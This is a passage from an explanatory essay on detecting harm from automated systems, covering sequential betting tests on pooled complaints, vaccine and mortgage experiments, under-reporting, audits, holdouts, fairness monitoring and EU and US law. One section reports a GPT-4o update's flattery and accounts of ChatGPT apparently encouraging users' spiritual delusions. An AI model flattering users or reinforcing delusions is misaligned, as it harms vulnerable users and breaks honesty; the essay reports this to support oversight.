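An administrator who waits for a fixed number of reports before testing for harm may let it continue for months. Testing after every report is faster, but an ordinary significance test isn't designed to be repeated this way. Each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm, and anyone who keeps testing for long enough will eventually get one.

Dai and colleagues adapt a method that works like a series of bets. In the example of the women over 60, imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets before each report that it will come from one of them. The gambler's money grows by 85% whenever it does and shrinks by 15% whenever it doesn't. If the women send exactly 15% of the reports, the gambler breaks even on average (0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1). If they send more, the money grows on average.

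By Ville's inequality, someone playing a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning €1 into €20, however long the game lasts. If the gambler reaches €20, the administrator therefore has good evidence that the group's share is above 15%. This holds even if the administrator checks after every report and stops as soon as the total reaches €20.

Testing many groups at once creates more chances for a false alarm, so the administrator raises the target. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the gambler betting on each group has to reach €290 (29 / 0.1). With 115 groups, the target is €1,150. The higher target takes only a little longer to reach because winnings compound. If the women over 60 really send 30% of the reports, their gambler typically reaches €290 after about 80 reports and €1,150 after about 100. A share close to the threshold takes far longer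 to detect. If they send 20% of the reports, reaching €290 takes about 630 reports, even with the best possible bet size. Nobody knows the best size in advance, so Dai and colleagues adjust it as reports arrive.

They also tested a simpler method that counts each group's reports and raises an alarm when the count is too high to be plausibly due to chance. One version keeps false alarms below the chosen limit for any number of reports. A faster version uses an approximation that is accurate only when there are many reports.

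### Myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination

The first experiment used real reports. Some Covid-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, especially in young men. The United States collects reports of possible side effects in its Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Patients can report voluntarily, but manufacturers and health professionals must report.

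Dai and colleagues ran their tests on the Covid-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis, in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and estimated each group's share of the vaccinated population from national figures. The table shows when the betting method would have raised an alarm in 2021.

| β | Men aged 18 to 29 | Boys aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
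| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3.0 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

The alarm for boys came later partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until 10 May. Doctors had described individual cases early in 2021, but studies identified young men as the group at highest risk only later. The method might therefore have found the pattern sooner and with less data.

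The researchers in the experiment already knew which illness to look for. An administrator watching hundreds of symptoms would need a higher threshold for each, though the early cases might have suggested which one to test. Over-representation also does not prove that a vaccine caused the illness. Young men develop myocarditis more often than most people even without vaccination, so doctors would still need to compare the number of cases with the number normally expected.

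### Refused mortgages

The second experiment is closer to the case of the refused woman, but the researchers had to simulate the reports. US lenders publish data on mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Martinez and Kirchner, journalists at the news site The Markup, had used the 2019 data to show that racial gaps in approval remained after they accounted for applicants' finances.

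Dai and colleagues used applications for conventional loans at three of the largest lenders, including those of about 183,000 refused applicants. They formed 115 groups by combining race, sex and age. They counted applicants as harmed if a lender refused them although their debts were low relative to their income. This measure is imperfect because lenders also consider credit history and other factors.

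They then simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, refused applicants with healthier finances were more likely to report, with probabilities from 90% for the healthiest to 10% for the weakest. In the second, every refused applicant reported. In the third, refused applicants with weaker finances were more likely to report. The table shows the average number of reports before the betting method's first alarm, over 100 random orderings. The figure in brackets is the true relative risk of the group the method identified.

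| β | Healthier applicants report more | All refused applicants report | Weaker applicants report more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

With a higher threshold, the method finds groups that suffer more, but it takes much longer. In the first column, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increases the true relative risk from 1.70 to 1.98 and requires 26 times as many reports. At the highest threshold, one of the 100 orderings produced no alarm within 40,000 reports. The method that relies on an approximation was much faster, needing only 85 reports at a β of 1.2 in the first pattern, but the groups it found were less severely affected, with a true relative risk of 1.62. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with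 a low threshold and raising it later, which their method allows without invalidating the result.

The simulated applicants were far more willing to report than most real people. In health insurance, patients and doctors appeal between 1% and 12% of refusals, depending on the type of plan. If 1% of the 183,000 refused applicants reported, regardless of their finances, the database would receive about 1,830 reports. That would typically trigger an alarm at a β of 1.4, which needs 1,073 reports, but not at 1.6, which needs 2,714.

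The results were also better than the mathematics guarantees. The thresholds allowed for groups that reported up to 1.5 times as much as the average, relative to the harm they suffered. In the simulations, the highest ratio for any group ranged from 1.4 to 2.7, depending on the pattern. The groups that the betting method flagged did suffer more refusals of this kind, but Dai and colleagues needed the full mortgage data to confirm this, and an administrator who had only the reports could not have done so.

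### When harmed people report less

The method allows for groups that report too much, but not for harmed groups that report too little. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a system's users and suffers harm at 1.8 times the average rate, but its harmed members report at half the average rate. The group then sends 10% × 1.8 × 0.5 = 9% of the reports, so the method doesn't flag it, and it appears slightly better off than everyone else. Collecting ten times as many reports would only make the 9% estimate more precise.

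Such differences are plausible. In Miller and Sarat's survey, people with a discrimination grievance were less than half as likely to make a claim as people with grievances in general. Groups can also differ in how many of their members notice a harm, and a system can widen that difference. If a lender mostly refuses men by letter but excludes women by never sending them offers, the men can report their refusals and the women have nothing to report. An alarm is therefore evidence of harm if the assumption about reporting is right, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a system is fair.

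If nobody reports, there is nothing to test. The women who did not see the mechanic's advertisement would have sent no reports about it.

The test can also miss a harm that falls on everyone equally, because each group's share of the reports will match its share of the population. VAERS staff can detect some such harms by comparing the number of reports of a symptom with its historical frequency. That comparison would not help RealPage's tenants, who had no reason to report an overcharge they could not see.

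Unlike these people, the myocarditis patients had a diagnosis, so they knew they were ill, though not why. The pooled reports were needed only to link the illness to age, sex and a recent vaccination. A person who doesn't know they have lost something has nothing to report, and pooling cannot make up for the missing report.

### Measuring how readily people report

Researchers can sometimes estimate reporting rates from the reports themselves. New York residents can report fallen branches and dangerous trees to the city. If one neighbourhood sends few reports, the city cannot tell from the number alone whether the neighbourhood has few problems or residents who rarely report them.

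Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, solved this by using duplicate reports. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the rate of further reports before an inspector deals with it shows how often people report that kind of problem. Suppose the city follows 100 fallen branches for five days each after the first report and receives 50 further reports. That is 50 reports in 500 days, or 0.1 a day per branch, so a new branch would wait about ten days on average for its first report. If the same follow-up in a similar neighbourhood produced only 25 further reports, the average wait there would be 20 days.

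Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this method to reports about street trees from 2017 to 2020. The table shows their estimates of the average wait before anyone reported a problem with a tree of average size.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, high risk | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

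Across smaller areas, some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as others. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more White residents generally reported faster. Counting recorded problems would not have shown this, because the faster areas had no more of them per tree and, if anything, slightly fewer. The researchers checked their method on storm damage, because they knew roughly when it had happened. A similar analysis of more than 900,000 reports in Chicago also found large differences between neighbourhoods, though these did not always follow the same social patterns.

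The method needs several people to encounter the same problem and report it independently. Liu and colleagues say that it does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. The roofer's refusal is also private. Nobody else received her letter, so there will be no duplicate reports from which to estimate how readily people like her complain. The method would suit faults that many people see, such as software bugs, an example Liu and colleagues suggest. If a chatbot gave every user the same wrong answer about a medicine, the rate of repeated reports could show how quickly different groups report such errors. But the method would miss errors that nobody recognises, because nobody would report them.

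### Turning reports into changes

Even a reliable pattern of complaints corrects a system only if someone acts on it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes permanent reporting systems for deployed AI, where people would report problems with a particular system and an administrator would combine the reports over time. Certain patterns would lead to action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version. The administrator could be the system's developer, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a charity.

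The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects complaints about banks and lenders and passes each one to the company concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from analysing these complaints together, although academic researchers have found worrying trends in them. By contrast, staff at the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for patterns across reports and have discovered several vaccine side effects this way.

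The withdrawn GPT-4o update was an unusually favourable case for complaints because it affected many kinds of users at once and its flattery was often funny, so people shared examples widely. Likes and reposts on Twitter roughly combined their reports. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to have encouraged spiritual delusions. Dai and colleagues say that OpenAI took no comparably decisive public action on these crises. They acknowledge that delusions are harder to fix than a faulty update, but suspect that Reddit's long personal accounts were also weaker evidence of a general problem than Twitter's visible totals. This explanation is speculative, since the two cases differed in many ways.

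The proposal could also capture some harms that please users, because the people entitled to report may include users' friends and relatives. A man who believes a chatbot's claim that he has a special destiny is unlikely to complain, but his partner might. This doesn't help when the relatives share the belief or don't know about the chatbot.

Two earlier projects each gathered evidence on a single question. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers used Mozilla's RegretsReporter browser extension to record YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people outside English-speaking countries were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the findings had led it to change its algorithm. FairFare collects data on what ride-hailing drivers earn, and Dai and colleagues report that its figures helped drivers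 to organise and led to legislation. FairFare depends less on drivers noticing a loss, because they submit their earnings data rather than complaints.

Both projects relied on volunteers and outside organisers. Dai and colleagues point out that such work is hard to sustain, and that another tool for checking drivers' pay, UberCheats, no longer exists. An outside administrator also has to find out the make-up of the population subject to the system in order to have something to compare the reports with. Mortgage lenders have to publish much of this information, but a charity collecting reports about hiring software would usually have to ask the employers for it. A developer that runs its own reporting system has the information and can change the product, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. Any administrator may receive false reports from people trying to manipulate the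 result.

Operators can also respond to complaints by discouraging them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studies 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems, and lists restricting such challenges as one of six ways institutions responded. A complaint count becomes a less reliable measure of harm once an operator or a training process optimises a system to lower it, because the count can fall when people stop noticing or reporting harm, even if the harm continues.

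## Finding harm without waiting for a complaint

An organisation can also measure what its system does without waiting for anyone to report a problem. It can recheck a sample of decisions, run test cases through the system, exclude some people from it, compare groups, or follow people for several years. These methods can find harms that nobody noticed, but only if the organisation measures the right thing.

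### Rechecking decisions that nobody challenged

The licensing agency heard only from drivers it had wrongly refused. Suppose it now picks 400 of the 20,000 drivers it approved last month at random, and an optician tests their eyes again. Forty of them fail. The estimated share of wrong approvals is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 7.1% to 12.9%

The agency has therefore wrongly approved between 1,400 and 2,600 drivers, and it can weigh these wrong approvals against the wrong refusals when it sets the pass mark.

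The precision depends on how many decisions the agency reviews and very little on how many it made. If independent doctors reviewed a random 400 of the roughly 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials that nobody appealed, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about 5 percentage points. Measuring rare errors takes a larger sample. If all 400 drivers had passed the second eye test, the true share of wrong approvals could still be as high as 0.75% (roughly 3 divided by the sample size), or 150 drivers.

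Reviewers also make mistakes, which distort the results most when the system's own errors are rare. Suppose the optician passes 20% of drivers with poor eyesight and fails 5% of those who see well. If 10% of the approvals are wrong, 12.5% of the sample will fail (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05), which is close enough to be useful. If only 1% are wrong, 5.75% will fail, and about six in seven of those failures will be drivers who see well. The agency can correct for this if a specialist rechecks some of the optician's results. Reviewers should also reach their own judgement before they see the model's, since people often change their answers to match an AI's.

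A review covers only people who have a file. It could not find the women to whom Facebook never showed the mechanic's job.

### Matched applications

Rechecking works poorly where either decision is defensible, as with applicants close to a bank's threshold. Researchers can detect unequal treatment in such cases by sending pairs of applications that differ in only one detail. The iTutorGroup applicant did this when she changed her date of birth, but most biases are too slight to show in a single pair.

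Economists have used the method on human recruiters for decades. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up CVs to 1,112 job openings in Boston and Chicago. Each employer received four CVs, two with names common among Black Americans and two with names common among White Americans. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) reports that the callback rate was 3.1 percentage points lower for the Black names.

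*Audits as Evidence* also examines what researchers gain by sending more applications to each job. Suppose half the applicants are White and an employer ignores names. If it contacts two of four applicants, both will be White by chance one time in six. If it contacts four of eight, all four will be White only one time in 70. With eight applications, the result for a single job starts to provide evidence about whether that employer discriminates.

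Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters used this approach on some of the largest companies in the United States. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) describes how they began with the 2018 Fortune 500 and kept companies that advertised enough entry-level jobs in enough places. In each of five waves they aimed to sample 25 vacancies per company, and they tried to send every vacancy four pairs of applications, each pair with one Black and one White applicant. They assigned education and work history at random and recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant by phone or email. The final sample had about 84,000 applications. In a 2022 paper, they reported that employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often, and that a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

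No jobseeker could have noticed a gap of 2.1 points. If employers contact 25% of White applicants, detecting that gap takes about 6,500 applications from each group, by the auditor's formula from the lending example. Each company in this experiment received at most 1,000 applications, 500 from each group. If the applications were independent, that is enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 7.5 points or more. The experiment could therefore measure discrimination across large employers and identify the worst of them, but a company without a statistically significant gap might still discriminate.

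Testing an AI model this way takes seconds and wastes no recruiter's time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 mainstream language models, from GPT-3.5 to current ones. They ran 24,024 paired tests per model for race and, for 13 of the models, 48,048 each for sex. Only one model favoured White-sounding names, and it also favoured male names. Models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour female names.

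Jakob and colleagues' experiments suggest that complaints might be slow to reveal bias in this direction, but Gao and colleagues tested the models directly. An employer's screening product adds its own instructions, data and cut-off scores, so finding out how a particular employer treats applicants requires testing that product.

### Holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of people that an operator keeps off a system. Because the group is random, its average outcome shows roughly what would have happened to everyone else without the system. The laid-off supervisor and RealPage's renters had no such group to compare themselves with.

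Facebook has run an advertising holdout in which a random 0.5% of users saw no advertisements, according to the working-paper version of *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. The experiment had lasted more than nine years by 2022, when researchers surveyed users who saw advertisements and users who did not, according to Kellogg Insight, a magazine published by Northwestern University's business school. By then, millions of people had gone that long without an advertisement in their news feeds.

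In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) measured how much people would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a while. They carried out some of the offers, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. In a representative sample of 53,083 users, they found no significant difference between people who saw ads and people who didn't. Nils Wernerfelt, one of the researchers, said they had expected people to dislike the ads. Either people mind them very little, or they find enough useful products through them to make up for the annoyance.

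The result compares seeing advertisements with seeing none, so we cannot infer from it whether a different delivery rule would show more women the mechanic's job. It also measures how much people value Facebook, so it could miss the harm to a user who bought things she could not afford because of the advertisements but still values the site as much as anyone.

Holdouts can detect very small losses. Suppose a shopping app's recommendations raise the share of users who miss a bill each month from 2.0% to 2.2%. Nobody who misses a bill could trace it to the app. If the operator compares a small holdout with all its other users, the number it needs to hold out for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

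n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.002² ≈ 38,000

That is 0.4% of the users of an app with 10 million. The operator would also have to find out who missed a bill, which its records do not show. A regional lender with 5,000 customers could not detect the difference.

Even a large holdout measures only average effects, so a system that helps most people can pass the test while it harms a substantial minority. Holdouts can also mislead when the system affects the people kept off it. If a landlord turns off the rent software for a random tenth of her flats, she may still raise those rents after seeing what the neighbours charge. The two groups would then pay similar rents, and the software would look harmless. Holding out whole cities would avoid this, but there are far fewer cities than flats, so the estimate would be much less precise. Operators also have to justify keeping people off a system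 that may be good for them.

### Monitoring outcomes by group

A bank can also compare its refusal rates for women and men continuously. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a method that uses the same kind of gambler as Dai and colleagues' database of reports. Here the gambler bets on the decisions themselves, so the result does not depend on who complains. For the lending model it works as follows:

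1. The gambler starts with €1 and stakes a fraction λ of her money on the model treating the next woman worse than the next man.
2. The monitor takes one decision about a woman and one about a man. If the model refuses only the woman, the gambler's money grows by the fraction λ. If it refuses only the man, her money shrinks by λ. If both get the same result, nothing changes.
3. She adjusts λ according to the results so far, up to a limit of one half. A negative λ is a bet that the model treats men worse.
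4. The monitor raises an alarm when she reaches €20.

The chance of a false alarm is again at most 1 in 20. If the model refuses 30% of women and 25% of men, the best stake is 12.5%, and she would typically reach €20 after about 960 pairs. She would need about 5,800 pairs for a gap of 2 points and about 70 for a gap of 20 points. In practice she takes longer because she has to learn the best stake as she goes. Chugg and colleagues prove that halving the gap roughly quadruples the expected number of pairs needed.

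The monitoring can continue when the bank retrains its model. In an experiment on US census data, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting method detected the change and kept false alarms within the chosen limit. An ordinary test, repeated on each new batch of data without a correction for the repetition, raised far too many false alarms. The corrected test was slower than the betting method and sometimes still exceeded the false-alarm limit after the switch.

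The method also allows for data that do not represent everyone, such as files the bank collected mostly from one region, by giving more weight to the people it was less likely to include. This slows detection. A bank can also choose to ignore gaps below some tolerance, but that can slow detection too. If it tolerates 4 points, detecting a 5-point gap takes roughly 25 times as long as it would with no tolerance, because the wait depends on the 1 point above the tolerance.

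An outside auditor may only be able to submit cases and see the model's decisions. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies how to reach a reliable verdict with as few queries as possible. If the auditor can also see the model's scores, a gap in scores between groups is useful but indirect evidence of a gap in decisions, because scores can differ without moving anyone across the decision threshold.

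As with Wachter and colleagues' measure, the result depends on whom the monitor compares. Comparing the women and men who would have repaid comes closest to what the bank wants to know, but the bank never learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

### Following people for years

A bank that monitors its loans for only 12 months will miss those that become unaffordable in month 19. To find such harm, it can randomly select applicants on the day it decides their applications, including some it refuses, and record what has happened to them after one, three and five years.

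The bank can partly avoid the wait by using old records. Among loans it made five years ago, it can find the borrowers who missed a payment in the first year and count how many repaid in full. If most did, first-year payments are a poor proxy for repayment. The bank can check this without a complaint or any data on sex or race. But these borrowers all passed the bank's threshold, so few of them will have incomes like the roofer's.

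To learn about people like her, the bank would have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it approves 1,200 of them at random. Seasonal workers made up about 7% of refused applicants in the earlier example, so they would receive about 82 of the loans. If 78 repay in full, the estimated repayment rate is 95%, with a confidence interval of about 88% to 98%. The bank's model had given them only a 60% chance of a first year without a missed payment, so the bank would have found the fault that the roofer's complaint was unlikely to expose.

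The study would cost the bank about €1 million if 30% of the other 1,118 borrowers defaulted and it lost €3,000 on each default. About 335 people would also have a default on their records that they would have avoided if the bank had refused them loans. The bank would need to warn borrowers of the risk, and could reduce the harm by lending smaller amounts.

Long studies also lose participants. Suppose an employment service follows 1,000 jobseekers for five years, and 600 of them answer the last survey. Sixty say they are out of work, which is 10% of those who answered. Nobody knows whether the other 400 have work, so the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. People who have lost their home or fallen ill may be the least likely to answer. Tax or credit records would supply much of the missing information, if the service has a legal right to use them.

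Follow-up results arrive late, though they still apply to a retrained model if its objective has not changed. Without a comparison group, they also cannot show whether the system or something else, such as a recession, caused people's difficulties.

### Choosing the wrong outcome

The health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed several of these checks. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, and it would have given identical scores to two patients who differed only in race.

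People who design a check usually share the system designers' idea of success. If the bank's staff think of a good borrower as one who pays on time, their monitor will have the same blind spot as the model. Chugg and colleagues warn that a poorly designed audit can certify a system as fair while hiding problems with things that are harder to verify, such as where its data came from. That may be worse than no audit, because the operator can use the certificate to answer complaints.

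It helps to measure at least one outcome that the developers did not use in training, but that outcome may also be flawed. For example, the number of chronic conditions in a patient's records depends on how often she sees a doctor. If poorer patients go less often, their records will understate how ill they are, so it was useful that Obermeyer and colleagues also had laboratory results.

### Operators with little reason to look

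Operators generally have the least reason to look for the harms that make them money. The bank might profit from the loan experiment, because it would learn which good borrowers it was turning away. But the phone company that overcharges its customers by $2 each would learn only that it owed them $20 million.

Outsiders can find some harms, as they did by pooling drivers' pay records and shoppers' screenshots, but they cannot create a holdout. More than half of the people who wrote the Facebook study worked for Meta, and Wernerfelt told Kellogg Insight that an academic could not get the resources for such a study alone. The finding can still be correct, but a company that controls an experiment usually also controls whether anyone learns the result.

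Legal risk can discourage publication too. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) suggests that American employers continue to analyse their workforce data, but under attorney-client privilege. An employer that does so may find and fix a fault, but the applicants it had already rejected would probably never know.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

An operator cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Many organisations do not record ethnicity or disability, and the GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health and religion but not sex or age. The AI Act made an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems and need such data to find and correct bias.

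The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, moves this exception to a new Article 4a and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. The regulation's preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, which would include the licensing agency's tool.

An organisation may use the data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit who can see the data, may not give other parties access to them, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed requiring only that the use be necessary, and the Council and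 Parliament raised the standard. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, still concludes that the changes weaken or complicate the safeguards.

These safeguards protect people from employers who could misuse data on their ethnicity or health, but they also hinder some of the methods above. The ban on access by other parties could prevent an independent auditor from running the comparison, and the duty to delete the data may make it hard to follow the same people for five years.

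The extension also expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias, but for systems used in areas such as hiring and access to essential services, that duty starts only in December 2027. An agency that only uses a model may check whether the model treats ethnic groups differently, but Article 4a does not require it to.

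### Disparate impact in the United States

In the United States, organisations have had a reason to compare groups because they can be liable for disparate impact even if nobody meant to discriminate. The federal government began to reduce enforcement in April 2025, when President Trump directed agencies by executive order to give such cases low priority.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then told its staff to close, by the end of September 2025, most pending complaints that alleged only disparate impact (Mondaq, *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*). In December, the Justice Department dropped this form of liability from its rules for programmes that receive federal money (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*, 2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did the same for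 its enforcement of credit law in April 2026 (National Law Review, *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination*), and the Education Department did so for schools in July.

In October 2026 the EEOC sent a final rule for White House review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, which contain the 80% rule. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, these parts are expected to include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. The EEOC also plans to drop the guidelines' record-keeping requirements and its annual workforce survey. Together, these changes could remove the main federal requirement to collect data on applicants' race and sex.

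Supporters of the retreat argue that liability for unequal results pushes organisations to discriminate to balance their numbers. The executive order describes disparate-impact liability as "mandating, rather than proscribing, discrimination". The housing department has proposed withdrawing its own disparate-impact rules because it says they presume discrimination whenever outcomes vary between groups. ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026) reports the American Bankers Association's view that the rules endanger necessary and non-discriminatory lending practices.

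Opponents reply that the legal test is whether a practice is justified. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that any screening device, including an AI one, should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, so she regards existing civil rights law as one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable. Democratic senators told the consumer bureau that its rule would "open the floodgates" for discrimination in lending, according to Black Enterprise's *CFPB Ends Key Lending Anti-discrimination Requirements Under Trump Administration*.

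The supporters are right that a company can balance its numbers without repairing anything. A bank, for example, could lower the threshold for women and still predict the wrong thing. But the housing department overstates the presumption. Under its 2013 test, a landlord or lender could defend a practice that produced a gap by proving that it was necessary for a legitimate purpose (National Law Review, *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act*, 2026). A faulty proxy like the one in the health software would be hard to defend under that test, because predicting cost was not necessary for finding the sickest patients.

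Agencies can still use group statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) reports that they are doing so. This approach is poorly suited to misspecified objectives, because a model trained on health spending can overlook sick Black patients without anyone intending harm.

The retreat does not change the employment statute, which still allows private disparate-impact claims, so Mobley's lawsuit against Workday can continue. But an agency with data on thousands of applicants can investigate a suspicious gap before anyone complains, whereas a private lawsuit needs someone who already suspects that something is wrong.
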